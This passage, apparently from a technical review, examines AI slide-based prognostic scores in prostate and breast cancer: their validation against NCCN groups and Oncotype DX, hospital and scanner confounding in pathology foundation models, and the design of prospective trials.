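|---|---|---|---|
| Distant metastasis, 5 years | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Distant metastasis, 10 years | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Biochemical recurrence, 5 years | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Biochemical recurrence, 10 years | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Death from prostate cancer, 10 years | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Death from any cause, 10 years | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.08 |

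All six differences in these corrected results were statistically significant. The original paper described the slides as pretreatment biopsies, but Esteva, Feng and colleagues (2023) disclosed in their *Author Correction* that some of the tissue was taken after treatment. Doctors may take such a biopsy because they suspect a relapse, so the tissue could reveal the outcome. Removing these men from the 1,109 in the validation set barely changed the MMAI's lead for five-year metastasis, which had been 0.84 against 0.74. The group did not retrain the models without the later tissue.

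The group also chose the validation set by its results rather than by a simple random draw, picking a split in which the NCCN groups had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.75 for five-year metastasis, the range in earlier studies. This guards against an untypical sample, but it uses the validation patients' outcomes to select them and caps the AUC of the NCCN groups at 0.75 without capping that of the MMAI. The validation was internal, because the men came from the same five trials as the training patients and one model of scanner digitised every slide.

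### The image's share of the gain

The MMAI outperformed the NCCN groups partly because it used the image and partly because it made better use of the clinical variables. The NCCN system puts a man with a PSA of 21 and a low-grade tumour in the same group as a man with a PSA of 100, a T3 tumour and a Gleason score of 10. The MMAI received the exact PSA and the separate Gleason patterns, so it could have ranked these two men correctly without the slide image. It also received each man's age, which the NCCN groups do not use and which probably explains much of the MMAI's lead in predicting death from any cause.

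Esteva's group trained versions of the model with fewer inputs to measure what each input contributed. One used images alone, one added the three NCCN variables, and the full version added age and the two Gleason patterns. Each addition improved performance. But because every version included the images, the experiment doesn't show how much they add to the clinical variables. Measuring that would have required a comparison with a CatBoost model trained on the six clinical variables alone.

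Under the formula for combining two unrelated predictors, additional information would need an AUC of about 0.775 on its own to raise an AUC from 0.72 to 0.83. That is higher than the AUC of the NCCN groups. An image is unlikely to supply all of that information, because what it shows partly overlaps with the Gleason grade.

The same objection applies more widely. Most studies in the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification* reported that AI models discriminated better than NCCN-based approaches. In studies that compared AI with the three NCCN risk groups, a regression on the exact clinical values might also have outperformed the groups.

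### RTOG 9902 and STAMPEDE

Ross, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *External Validation of a Digital Pathology-based Multimodal Artificial Intelligence Architecture*, applied two frozen MMAI models to RTOG 9902, a trial in men with high-risk or locally advanced prostate cancer. Of its 397 patients, 337 had slides, and 19 of those were excluded for poor image quality, leaving 318. Nearly all the men were in the NCCN high-risk group, so the researchers compared the models with individual clinical factors and the number of high-risk features rather than with NCCN risk group.

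The subdistribution hazard ratio for metastasis was 2.33 (1.60 to 3.38) per standard deviation increase in the metastasis score. For the score trained on prostate cancer death, the ratio was 3.54 (2.38 to 5.28). These ratios keep men who die of other causes in the risk set, so they describe the effect on the share of men who have the event. Ross's group describes both associations as independent of the clinical factors, but those factors are also inputs to the score, so this does not isolate the image's contribution.

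After ten years, 32% of the men in the top quarter of the score had metastases, compared with 7% of the other men. About 13% of all the men, roughly 42 people, had developed metastases, and about 60% of those 42 were in the top quarter. Treated as a two-group test, the score has an AUC of about 0.70, which is a useful separation among men who all have the same NCCN label. But the top quarter was defined relative to the men in this trial, so the result does not validate a fixed cut-off for other hospitals. The same cooperative group had also run the trials used to develop the score.

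*External validation of a digital pathology-based multimodal artificial intelligence-derived prognostic model* (Parker, Mendes and colleagues, 2025) tested the model in STAMPEDE, a large trial platform for men starting long-term hormone therapy. The study scored 3,167 of 5,213 eligible patients from 112 sites. This was a harder test because half already had metastases, whereas the model was trained on men with localised cancer. After adjustment for allocated treatment, the hazard of prostate cancer death was 1.40 times as high (1.30 to 1.51) for each standard deviation increase in the score. The next table gives the five-year risk of dying from prostate cancer.

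| Extent of disease | Lower three quarters of scores | Top quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No metastases, nodes clear | 3% | 11% |
| No metastases, nodes affected | 11% | 20% |
| Metastases, low volume | 27% | 43% |
| Metastases, high volume | 48% | 68% |

The score separated patients in every row, so it adds prognostic information to the extent of disease, but it does not come close to replacing it. Men with a low score and high-volume metastases had more than four times the risk of men with a high score and clear nodes. If a quarter of the men in each row had a high score, the AUC for high versus low score would be about 0.66 in the first row and 0.57 or 0.58 in the others.

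The hazard ratio of 1.40 is much smaller than the 3.54 in RTOG 9902. Both are per standard deviation, and the spread of scores differs between the cohorts, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, a weaker association is plausible once the cancer has spread, because a prostate biopsy does not show how much tumour there is elsewhere. Parker's group formed the quarters separately within disease and treatment groups and describes that analysis as ad hoc. Artera helped fund the study, and some of its employees were co-authors.

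### Breast scores compared with grade

Doctors already get one prognostic factor for breast cancer from the slide, the three-level Nottingham grade. In *Validation of a deep learning-based AI model for breast cancer risk stratification*, Pouplier, Sharma and colleagues compared this grade with Stratipath Breast, a commercial slide score, in 2,466 Danish women from a population database. This was not a trial, but the database had long follow-up. All were postmenopausal, had hormone-sensitive tumours diagnosed between 2000 and 2003, and had received no chemotherapy, in line with the guidelines of the time.

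For distant recurrence, the C-index was 0.71 with Stratipath's five risk groups and 0.72 with grade. Both values appear to come from models that also include age, tumour size, number of affected nodes and oestrogen receptor level, and these variables probably account for much of both values. Among women with grade 2 tumours, the model with the slide score still had a C-index of 0.71, although the risk groups were only borderline significant (P = 0.05).

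In this cohort, stage I cancer was less common in the lowest-risk group (14% of women) than in the highest (27%), the reverse of what the scores would suggest. The entry rules can explain this. A woman qualified if her tumour was larger than 20 mm, if one to three nodes were affected, or if she had a ductal tumour of grade 2 or 3. Women with smaller ductal tumours of grade 1 therefore qualified only if they had affected nodes. In such a cohort, survival curves by score alone understate the score's association with outcome, and adjusted hazard ratios are a better guide. Relative to group 1, these were 1.91, 2.63, 3.18 and 3.25 for groups 2 to 5, so adjusted risk was nearly the same in the two highest groups.

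### Breast scores compared with a genomic test

Many doctors use Oncotype DX to decide whether to give chemotherapy for hormone-sensitive, HER2-negative breast cancer. The test measures the activity of 21 genes and costs about $3,500. TAILORx, a trial of 10,273 women with no cancer in their lymph nodes, used its recurrence score to assign treatment. Women with a score below 11 received hormone-blocking (endocrine) therapy alone, and those with 26 or more also received chemotherapy. Women with scores from 11 to 25 were randomised to endocrine therapy with or without chemotherapy, and on average those who went without it did no worse.

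Shamai, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning on histopathological images to predict breast cancer recurrence risk*, trained a model on 5,877 of these women to estimate the recurrence score, not recurrence itself. They tested it on 2,407 others from the trial. The AUC for identifying a recurrence score of 26 or more was 0.780 with clinical variables alone, 0.886 with images alone and 0.898 with both. Unlike the prostate study, this one included a clinical-only model, which shows how much the images add. Adding images to the clinical variables raised the AUC by 0.118, while adding clinical variables to the images raised it by only 0.012. Grade was the most informative clinical variable on its own but added nothing once the model had the images.

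These AUCs measure agreement with a genomic test. The model predicted outcomes about as well as Oncotype DX. Women with an estimated score of 26 or more had 2.88 times the hazard of distant recurrence of women with lower scores (1.73 to 4.79), and the corresponding ratio for Oncotype DX was 2.60 (1.56 to 4.33). Neither test significantly predicted disease-free survival, which also counts second cancers and deaths from any cause.

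The AUC was between 0.858 and 0.903 in external cohorts totalling 5,497 patients from Israel, the United States and Australia. Shamai's group rescaled the scores in each cohort by a single factor, which leaves the AUC unchanged but moves patients across the cut-offs. About 100 local patients were enough to estimate the factor. In some tumours, different slides gave markedly different scores, so the choice of slide can change a patient's risk group.

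ECOG-ACRIN, the cancer research group that ran TAILORx, and the sequencing company Caris Life Sciences developed a different kind of model, ICM+, which combines slides and clinical variables with gene activity. The aim was to predict distant recurrence better than Oncotype DX, according to Caris Life Sciences' *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence AI Models Integrating Image Clinical and Molecular Data* (2025). The researchers used 4,462 tumour samples, 63% of them for training, according to The ASCO Post's *Can Multimodal AI Models Predict Distant Recurrence Risk*. ECOG-ACRIN announced the publication of the test in *A new AI-powered test offers more accurate prediction* (2026).

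A third model, Ataraxis Breast CTX, combines slide features with T and N categories, receptor status, tumour type and age. Its developers trained it on other patients and froze it before testing it in 6,735 TAILORx participants, according to OncLive's conference report *Ataraxis Breast CTX AI Model Identifies Chemotherapy-Responsive Subset* (2026). The table compares both models with Oncotype DX. The cross-validation figures come from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR).

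| Model and test patients | Outcome | C-index of model | C-index of Oncotype DX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICM+, cross-validation | Distant recurrence over 15 years | 0.705 | 0.617 |
| ICM+, held-out samples | Distant recurrence, whole period | 0.733 | 0.631 |
| ICM+, held-out samples | Distant recurrence after year 5 | 0.705 | 0.527 |
| CTX, endocrine therapy alone | Disease-free interval | 0.74 | 0.65 |
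| CTX, with chemotherapy | Disease-free interval | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Both models clearly outperformed the genomic test, Oncotype DX, at ranking patients, but they also use clinical variables that doctors already have, while Oncotype DX measures only genes, which weakens the comparison. RSClin, which combines the recurrence score with clinical features, is a fairer comparator. CTX also outperformed RSClin, with C-indices of 0.74 against 0.68 for patients on endocrine therapy alone and 0.72 against 0.64 for those given chemotherapy.

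The other weakness is that Oncotype DX determined treatment in the trial, so women on endocrine therapy alone mostly had scores of 25 or less. This narrow range lowers the test's C-index in that group. In the trial as a whole, women with the highest recurrence scores were all assigned chemotherapy, so any benefit from it makes Oncotype DX look less predictive, as it can with stage in bowel cancer.

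ICM+ also needs gene sequencing as well as the slide, so it lacks the main practical advantage of slide scores, which is that hospitals already have the slides. It did not outperform the genomic score at predicting recurrence in the first five years, according to VJOncology's *Multimodal AI predicts breast cancer recurrence in TAILORx*. ECOG-ACRIN's *From the Co-Chairs* (2025) reports that the molecular data best predicted early recurrence, while the images were best for late recurrence.

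### Predicting outcome and predicting benefit

All the results so far concern prognosis, meaning how well a patient is likely to do. A prognostic score can be useless for choosing a treatment if the drug works equally well, or equally badly, at every level of the score. A predictive score identifies patients in whom the treatment itself works better. To test for this, researchers add a product term to the Cox model:

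h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(α·treated + γ·score + δ·treated·score)

The term "treated" is one for patients assigned the treatment and zero for the others. If γ is not zero, the score is prognostic. The hazard ratio of treatment for a patient with score s is exp(α + δs), so δ measures how much the treatment effect changes with the score. The interaction test is a test of whether δ differs from zero. It is reliable only in randomised patients, because doctors otherwise tend to treat the fitter ones.

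Detecting an interaction between treatment and score that is as large as the overall treatment effect takes about four times as many events as detecting the effect itself. In a trial that splits patients equally between arms, the variance of the log hazard ratio for treatment is about 4/D, where D is the number of events. If the events are divided equally between high- and low-score patients, the variance is about 8/D in each group and 16/D for the difference between the groups.

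Researchers often skip the test and report only that treatment helped significantly in the high-risk group but not in the low-risk group. A breast cancer study shows why that is not enough. Mamounas, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Multimodal–Multitask Deep Learning Approach*, trained a score called MI Clarity on slides and clinical variables from 2,271 women in NSABP B-42. That trial randomised women who had completed five years of endocrine therapy to five years of letrozole or placebo. The table gives letrozole's effect on distant recurrence.

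| Patients | Fewer recurrences per 100 women at 10 years | Hazard ratio, letrozole against placebo |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.23 | 0.621 (0.432 to 0.894) |
| High MI Clarity risk | 4.09 | 0.614 (0.413 to 0.913) |
| Low MI Clarity risk | 0.49 | 0.664 (0.266 to 1.659) |
| Nodes affected | 5.94 | 0.511 (0.325 to 0.803) |
| Nodes clear | −0.06 | not reported |

The two hazard ratios are almost the same, although the effect was statistically significant only in the high-risk group. The interaction test gave P = 0.817, or 0.868 for an image-only version. The score is prognostic, but there is no evidence that it is predictive. High-risk women gained more in absolute terms because they had more recurrences to prevent.

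That difference can still guide treatment, since a woman who stands to gain half a percentage point may reasonably decline five more years of side effects. But nodal status alone separated the women by benefit better than the score did. Absolute benefit differed by 6.0 points between women with affected and clear nodes, and by 3.6 points between the two score groups. The non-significant interaction doesn't prove that letrozole works equally well in both score groups. Based on the published intervals, the ratio of their hazard ratios could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.5. Mamounas's group did find a significant interaction among women who had had a mastectomy, but this was one of several subgroup analyses.

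In STAMPEDE, Parker's group adjusted for treatment allocation but did not report an interaction between treatment and score, so their analysis treats each drug's relative effect as the same at every score. The trials randomised docetaxel and abiraterone, so the same patients could be used to test for one. In 2023, Daniel Spratt and colleagues reported a significant interaction in tissue from RTOG 9408, using a separate Artera model built to identify men who benefit from hormone therapy.

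Shamai's group claims that its breast score shows who benefits from chemotherapy, but it did not run an interaction test on the score. Of the women the model classified as high-risk, 72% had a recurrence score of 26 or more, and TAILORx did not randomise women with scores that high. The researchers instead analysed all premenopausal women with recurrence scores of 16 to 25, whatever the model had predicted for them. Chemotherapy reduced their hazard of recurrence, second cancer or death (hazard ratio 0.59). When the researchers added a few randomly chosen women with lower recurrence scores, to simulate the 1.4% of high-risk classifications that were badly wrong, the ratio became 0.63 (0.46 to 0.86).

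This simulation shows that a small number of errors would not cancel the benefit already known from Oncotype DX, but doesn't show that chemotherapy works better in women with a high AI score. The claim assumes that women whom both tests place in the same group respond like everyone else with the same recurrence score. The test set hardly allowed a direct test, because only 78 women in it had a high AI score and a recurrence score of 16 to 25.

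CTX is the breast model with the strongest evidence of predicting benefit from chemotherapy. It estimates each woman's risk of recurrence with and without chemotherapy and labels her "high" if the predicted benefit is at least 2 percentage points, a threshold its developers had fixed earlier. They agreed the protocol with ECOG-ACRIN before analysing any outcomes. Among the 4,515 randomised women in the analysis, 478 (11%) were CTX-high. At five years, 95.2% of CTX-high women with chemotherapy and 89.6% without it were free of recurrence. In the CTX-low group, 97.8% were free of recurrence with or without chemotherapy. The interaction between CTX group and chemotherapy was significant (P = 0.016).

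The result depends on only about 11 recurrences by five years among CTX-high women who had chemotherapy and 27 among those who did not. Age could also explain part of the interaction, because it is one of the model's inputs and chemotherapy helped premenopausal women in TAILORx. To show that the slides add information, the developers would need to test the interaction between CTX and treatment in a model that also lets the effect of chemotherapy vary with age and recurrence score.

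TAILORx assigned 3,449 women to endocrine therapy alone and 3,458 to additional chemotherapy, but the CTX analysis includes only 2,464 and 2,051 of them, respectively. Missing slides should have reduced both groups about equally, and a gap this large is very unlikely to arise by chance. The analysis may have grouped women by the treatment they received, or left out those who did not follow their assignment. Either would reintroduce some of the selection bias that randomisation removes. Analysing all women with slides by their assigned treatment would resolve this.

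## Experiments on what the scores read from a slide

A slide score can predict survival without responding to the tumour. Hospitals differ in how they fix, cut, stain and scan tissue, and in how long their patients live. A network that recognises a hospital's slides by their colour or sharpness can therefore learn that hospital's death rate instead of the features of a dangerous tumour.

Suppose a team trains and tests a network on 100 patients from each of two hospitals. Within five years, 40 patients from hospital A and 20 from hospital B die. A score that is high for every slide from A and low for every slide from B has a five-year AUC of 0.62, although it can't rank two patients from the same hospital. If the hospitals have the same mix of stages and the same gap in survival within each stage, the score's hazard ratio is about 2.3 even after adjustment for stage. The team could report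 the score as an independent prognostic factor, but it wouldn't predict survival in a third hospital.

### Site signatures in TCGA

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) showed in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* that this is a real risk in TCGA. Among more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer, stage differed between the contributing hospitals in all six types, and three-year progression-free survival differed in four.

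The group then trained a network to identify the hospital from the slide. Its average AUROC ranged from 0.964 in squamous lung cancer to 0.998 in clear cell kidney cancer. A network that used clinical data instead of images averaged only 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of the image network's accuracy. In breast cancer, Christiana Healthcare's slides were the easiest to recognise, and it was one of only two sites where most patients' cancers had progressed within three years. A survival model could therefore have gained accuracy just by recognising Christiana's slides.

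To measure how much models depend on such signatures, Howard's group ran cross-validation in two ways. In the ordinary version, patients from one hospital could be in both the training and the test set. In the other, each hospital's patients stayed together, and an optimisation method grouped the hospitals so that each fold had a similar share of patients with the outcome. Across 58 features, the AUROC was 0.069 lower on average in the second version.

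| Prediction from TCGA slides | AUROC, hospitals mixed | AUROC, hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year progression-free survival, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Three-year progression-free survival, head and neck cancer | 0.614 | 0.548 |
| Stage, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.599 | 0.521 |
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Mucinous type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

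The survival model for squamous lung cancer was already weak, and it lost all its predictive ability when the training and test slides came from different hospitals. Predictions of features with a clear basis in the tissue held up much better. For example, the prediction of grade in head and neck cancer did not get worse.

Staining may not explain the whole drop. Howard's group notes that separating hospitals can also remove a true biological association that exists at only one of them. To isolate the effect of staining, they took 69 breast cancer slides from a single hospital and applied an artificial staining change to 23 of them. A network identified the altered slides perfectly.

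Colour normalisation, which shifts all images towards a common palette, helped only a little. The altered slides remained detectable with an AUROC of at least 0.934, and the network that identified hospitals still averaged more than 0.850 with every method. Normalisation and random colour changes during training reduced the share of features that became undetectable when hospitals were separate, from 36% to between 18% and 27%. Both are worth using, but they do not replace separating the hospitals.

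Later survival papers have adopted the idea, though not always in clear terms. *DPsurv* (2025) describes its cross-validation on five TCGA cancers as "site-stratified" and cites Howard's group. That term can mean keeping all of a hospital's patients in the same set, or spreading them evenly over the training and test sets, as Howard's group used it for the hospital-recognition network. Readers should check which version a paper used, because only the first protects against site signatures.

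### Foundation models and the hospital

Training on pathology slides does not by itself remove the hospital signature, so foundation models may still pick it up even though they learn from far larger slide collections. In *Biased data, biased AI*, features from a network pretrained on images of everyday objects identified the source of TCGA slides with 70% accuracy, while features from a network with the same structure, trained to classify TCGA cancers, reached more than 86%.

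de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten foundation models on tiles from five cancer types and five TCGA centres. A simple classifier using the features of one model, Phikon-v2, named the centre with 99.3% accuracy, while the accuracy for cancer type was 83%.

For each tile, they also looked at the 50 tiles with the most similar features. Their robustness index divides the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre. Only Virchow2 had an index above 1, at 1.2, and Phikon-v2 had 0.74. When Phikon-v2's features led to the wrong cancer type, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the tile, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

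### Scanning the same slides again

Centres also differ in their patients, so these results cannot separate technical differences from biological ones. Rescanning the same slides avoids this problem because the tissue does not change. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (*Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, 2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five scanners, two of them the same model. They compared 14 feature extractors, including a baseline trained on everyday photographs.

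One test compared each slide's scan with the scans from another scanner to find the most similar one. Between a Grundium and a Philips scanner, the closest match was the same slide 81.8% of the time with CONCHv1.5, a feature extractor trained on images and text, but only 25.8% of the time with Phikon-v2. Between the two scanners of the same model, matching was almost perfect with every extractor.

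Thiringer's group then trained classifiers for grade and three receptors on TCGA slides and applied them to all five scans. The AUCs were mostly similar across scanners, but the classifications were less stable, with Fleiss' kappa between scanners (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) ranging from about 0.4 to 0.85 depending on the extractor and the task. Predicted probabilities also shifted systematically between most pairs of scanners. These were not survival models, but DoMore-v1-CRC showed the same pattern in QUASAR 2, where changing the scanner left the C-index the same but moved many patients into the poor class.

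Larger and newer models were not consistently more robust. Virchow2 had the best robustness index in de Jong's study but was among the least consistent across scanners in Thiringer's. The two studies test different things, so a model can handle differences between hospitals well on one measure and still be sensitive to the scanner. The extractors most robust to scanner differences were not the most accurate at predicting grade and receptor status.

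### Staining the same tissue again

Restaining takes more work, because a laboratory has to cut new sections from the tissue block. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, took one tumour for each of 14 diagnoses (sarcomas and tumours that resemble them), sent sections to 30 UK hospital laboratories for staining and scanned the returned slides on three machines. The slides' colours grouped mainly by scanner, not by laboratory. Features from the foundation model UNI-v2 grouped by diagnosis and then by scanner, with no visible grouping by laboratory. But each diagnosis was represented by a single patient's tumour, so the clear grouping by diagnosis may partly be grouping by patient.

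Chai's group measured diagnostic accuracy in a separate set of patients. Models trained on slides from one hospital had an average accuracy of up to 0.939 across the 14 diagnoses on other slides from that hospital. On 813 slides from 74 institutions, all scanned on the same make of machine, accuracy fell from 0.932 to 0.869 for the best model, TITAN, and from 0.821 to 0.466 for an older network without pathology pretraining. Differences between the patient groups may account for some of the drop. Adding 121 slides stained elsewhere to the training data significantly improved three of the six foundation models.

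PLISM is a more controlled dataset, with the same 46 tissue types stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used it to retrain seven foundation models so that matching tissue gets similar features whatever the stain or scanner. The table gives the range across the seven models. In the matching test, the software had to find the same piece of tissue among 256 candidates.

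| Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Matching across scanners | 75% to 98% | 99% to nearly 100% |
| Matching across stains | 56% to 83% | 88% to 93% |
| Robustness index (0 to 1) | 0.47 to 0.86 | 0.84 to 0.91 |

Changing the stain was a harder test than changing the scanner here, whereas scanners mattered more in Chai's data. One reason is that differently stained PLISM sections come from neighbouring slices and do not contain exactly the same cells, so a perfect match may be impossible. The 13 staining protocols may also differ more than those of 30 laboratories in one health system.

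The robustness index in the table is on a different scale from de Jong's. It compares neighbours of the same class from other centres with neighbours of another class from the same centre, and 0.47 means that the second, misleading kind was slightly more common. The researchers used this index to decide when to stop training, so the values after retraining are somewhat optimistic. The matching tests used only combinations of stain and scanner new to the models, but most of these included a stain or a scanner from the training data, and the pieces of tissue were the same.

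Retraining also improved every model's average AUC on 38 slide-level classification tasks, which suggests that the models did not lose useful information about the tissue. The tasks did not include survival prediction. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports similar gains for ten models.

Other teams correct for the scanner without changing the foundation model. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, penalised scanner differences when training the part of the system that makes the prediction. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, estimated the scanner's effect from other regions of the same slide. This cut the distance between the features of paired scans by 16% to 39%, so most of the scanner effect remained.

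A hospital might not need to cut new sections to test how staining affects a model's predictions. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) simulate staining changes of a known size on existing images, so a team can measure how much a given change alters the predictions.

### What the scores correlate with

Comparing a network's scores with facts about the tumour and the patient can also show what the network responds to. *Deep Learning Predicts Survival Across Squamous Tumor Entities From Routine Pathology* (Bitto, 2025) reports a model trained on head and neck cancers and tested on squamous cancers of four sites. The hazard ratio for death was 1.58 (1.17 to 2.12) in head and neck cancer, 1.39 (1.10 to 1.75) in cervical cancer and 1.31 (1.13 to 1.52) in lung cancer. It was not significant in oesophageal cancer.

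The score was strongly associated with human papillomavirus (HPV) status, tumour volume and smoking history, but the factors that mattered differed between cohorts. Some variation is inevitable, because a factor can't separate patients who all share it. Nearly all cervical cancers are HPV-positive, for example, so HPV status can explain little of the score's performance there. The network could also be responding to different things in different cohorts, which would make its performance in a new cohort hard to predict.

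Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, examined the 2024 DACHS score in more than 4,000 patients from the four cohorts of the original study. Scores were higher in poorly differentiated, deeper and node-positive tumours in almost all cohorts. The researchers also reviewed the 20 highest- and 20 lowest-scoring tumours in each cohort. The high-scoring tumours had more tumour budding, and their cancer cells more often touched fat cells at the invading edge. Comparing extremes exaggerates such differences, but the group also found the link with fat contact in wider samples.

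In 349 patients with complete data, fat contact, T category and nodal status together explained 29.6% of the variation in the score. Patients with fat contact had 8.44 times the odds of a high-risk classification (4.46 to 17.2) after adjustment for the other two factors, and T category was no longer significant. Cancer cells usually reach fat only after growing through the bowel wall, which makes the tumour T3 or T4, so fat contact includes much of the information in T category.

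In the MorphContrast study, Khan and colleagues trained separate survival models on single tissue types. The model that used only fat had an AUC of 0.622, about the same as stroma (0.604) and tumour tissue (0.601 to 0.605). With a few hundred patients, these differences are too small to rank the tissues. Fat near the tumour may contain prognostic information, which would fit Reitsam's findings. But the model could also be picking up differences in staining, which are easier to detect in fat because it has few other features. Testing the fat model within single hospitals would help to separate the two explanations.

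In TCGA, Reitsam's group found that Black patients were classed as high-risk more often than expected (P = 0.015), although some groups were small. The score was trained on German patients, so it can't have learned the survival rates of TCGA's hospitals. But a hospital's staining could still raise the scores of all its patients, and Howard's group showed that ancestry in TCGA is closely tied to the hospital. The association could also reflect real differences in how advanced the tumours were. Comparing patients of the same stage within the same hospital would show whether it persists.

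### Whether tracking known factors is a flaw

The networks behind the DACHS score learned from survival data, without labels for grade or fat contact. Their scores still rise with both in cohorts from several countries. This is good evidence that the networks respond to the tumour, because a staining signature would be unlikely to produce the same pattern in every cohort.

Whether the overlap is a problem depends on what is claimed for the score. A score may legitimately outperform stage by measuring grade, but that part of the score adds nothing to a model that already includes grade. A score that partly reflects HPV status may add little for throat cancer patients, because the eighth edition of TNM already stages them separately by HPV status. If a score partly reflects smoking history, doctors can get that information by asking the patient.

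Fat contact is different because routine pathology reports don't usually include it, so a score that detects it could add information. But a pathologist could also look for it on the same slide, so a fair test would compare the clinical model plus the pathologist's assessment with the clinical model plus the score. If the two models performed equally, the network would still have the advantage of being automatic, but it would not have detected anything that pathologists can't see.

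The remaining 70% of the variation in the DACHS score could reflect other prognostic features that were not in that regression, such as grade and budding. It could also be noise from training or a leftover effect of staining.

### What each kind of test can show

Rescanning slides changes only the scanner, whereas an external cohort changes many things at once. Rescanning also needs no survival data, and it reveals shifts in predicted risk that the C-index does not detect.

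Experiments on the tissue can also reveal a confounder that the development and external cohorts share. For example, if slides fade with age in every archive, and patients treated longer ago had worse survival in every country, a network that gives faded slides higher risk scores would have a good C-index in both cohorts. Cutting and staining fresh sections from the old tissue blocks would expose the error, because the old tumours' scores would fall.

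A score can be stable across scans and still not predict survival. In Thiringer's study, the baseline trained on everyday photographs had the smallest distances between scans of the same slide, but only because it gave all slides similar features. It was poor at matching slides and at predicting grade. A score that was the same for every patient would pass any rescanning test. Only patients' outcomes can show whether a stable score predicts survival, how strongly, and whether its absolute risks are right.

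External results are most informative when researchers report them separately for each hospital. *Explainable histomorphology-based survival prediction of glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype* (2026), a study of an aggressive brain cancer, reports a hazard ratio of 1.47 (1.26 to 1.72) between risk groups for all patients combined, adjusted for age, sex and a molecular marker. But in cross-validation, almost all the networks tested performed close to chance in one of the three hospitals. If a C-index counts only pairs of patients from the same hospital, a score can't raise it by recognising the hospital, and the score from the two-hospital example would get exactly 0.5.

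## Prospective trials and regulatory decisions

Nearly all results so far come from slides that researchers scored years after the patients were treated. In a prospective study, researchers instead apply the score to new patients while doctors are still choosing the treatment. As of 5 December 2026, no randomised trial had shown that patients live longer when their doctors have a pathology risk score. Regulators in the United States and Europe have nevertheless allowed companies to sell such scores, based mainly on results from stored slides.

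### What stored slides leave out

In a study of stored slides, patients without a usable slide are left out of the analysis. Parker's group could score only 61% of the eligible men in STAMPEDE. A hospital scoring new patients would lose fewer slides, but some biopsies would still contain too little tissue or scan badly, and doctors would have to treat those patients without a score. A prospective study can measure how often scoring fails and whether it fails more often in certain patients, such as those with very small tumours.

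A prospective trial can also measure delays, which matter because a result is of little use once the doctor and patient have chosen a treatment. DoMore Diagnostics, the company that sells Histotype Px, promises doctors risk information immediately after surgery. The software may need only minutes, but a laboratory first has to prepare and scan the slide. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes more steps for Artera's prostate software. A pathologist confirms the cancer and picks the slide with the highest Gleason score. The laboratory scans the slide, checks for blur and uploads it, and the pathologist then reviews and releases the report.

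Stored slides also can't show how doctors react to a score. They may ignore a result that contradicts the stage, or may already have planned the treatment that the score supports. The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) describes a study of diagnostic software in use. Three NHS trusts used the Paige Prostate Suite, which detects and grades cancer, and researchers examined its effect on pathologists' decisions, the running of the service and the use of resources. A risk score needs the same kind of study, plus years of follow-up to see whether patients do better.

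### Silent, single-arm and randomised designs

In a silent study, the software scores every new patient but doctors don't see the result. Researchers can record failures and delays, check the calibration and compare the frozen score with TNM stage in consecutive patients. The score doesn't affect treatment, so the risk to patients is very small, but the study can't show whether using the score would improve care.

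In a single-arm study, doctors see the score and use it to choose the treatment. Researchers can ask them for their plan before and after seeing the score, and count how often it changes. Showing that the changes helped patients is much harder. If 300 low-risk bowel cancer patients skip chemotherapy and 15 relapse, the relapse rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 8%. The study couldn't show whether chemotherapy would have lowered that rate to 4%, because it has no treated patients for comparison.

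A randomised trial can directly measure the benefit of using a risk score, but it may have to be very large. Suppose a score would change the treatment of 20% of patients and lower their five-year relapse risk from 30% to 20%, while the other 80% have a risk of 10% either way. If researchers randomise everyone to care with or without the score, the relapse rates are 12% with it and 14% without it. A trial would need about 4,400 patients in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

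Researchers could instead score everyone and randomise only the patients for whom the score and usual care suggest different treatments. The rates in that group are 20% and 30%, so the trial would need about 290 patients per arm, and researchers would have to score about 2,900 patients to find them. This trial would miss some practical problems, such as delays that affect patients whose treatment doesn't change.

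When a score is meant to spare patients treatment, the trial has to show that they do about as well without that treatment. If 5% of low-risk patients relapse with chemotherapy, ruling out an increase of 2 percentage points takes about 1,900 patients per arm. TAILORx randomised only the women with middle scores and used the score to assign treatment to the rest.

### Trials under way

The four prospective projects in the table all use Artera's prostate software.

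| Study | Design | Patients | What it examines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSTATE-IQ | Phase 3, randomised | Men with detectable PSA after removal of the prostate | Quality of life with personalised use of apalutamide, a hormone drug | First patient announced March 2025 |
| ASTuTE, Australia | Single group | Men with intermediate-risk cancer having radiotherapy | Effect of the score on decisions about hormone therapy | Recruiting in February 2026 |
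| VANGUARD PATH, UK | Stored biopsies, then new patients | Newly diagnosed men, especially those whose best treatment is unclear | Accuracy of the predictions, then use in clinics | Announced November 2025 |
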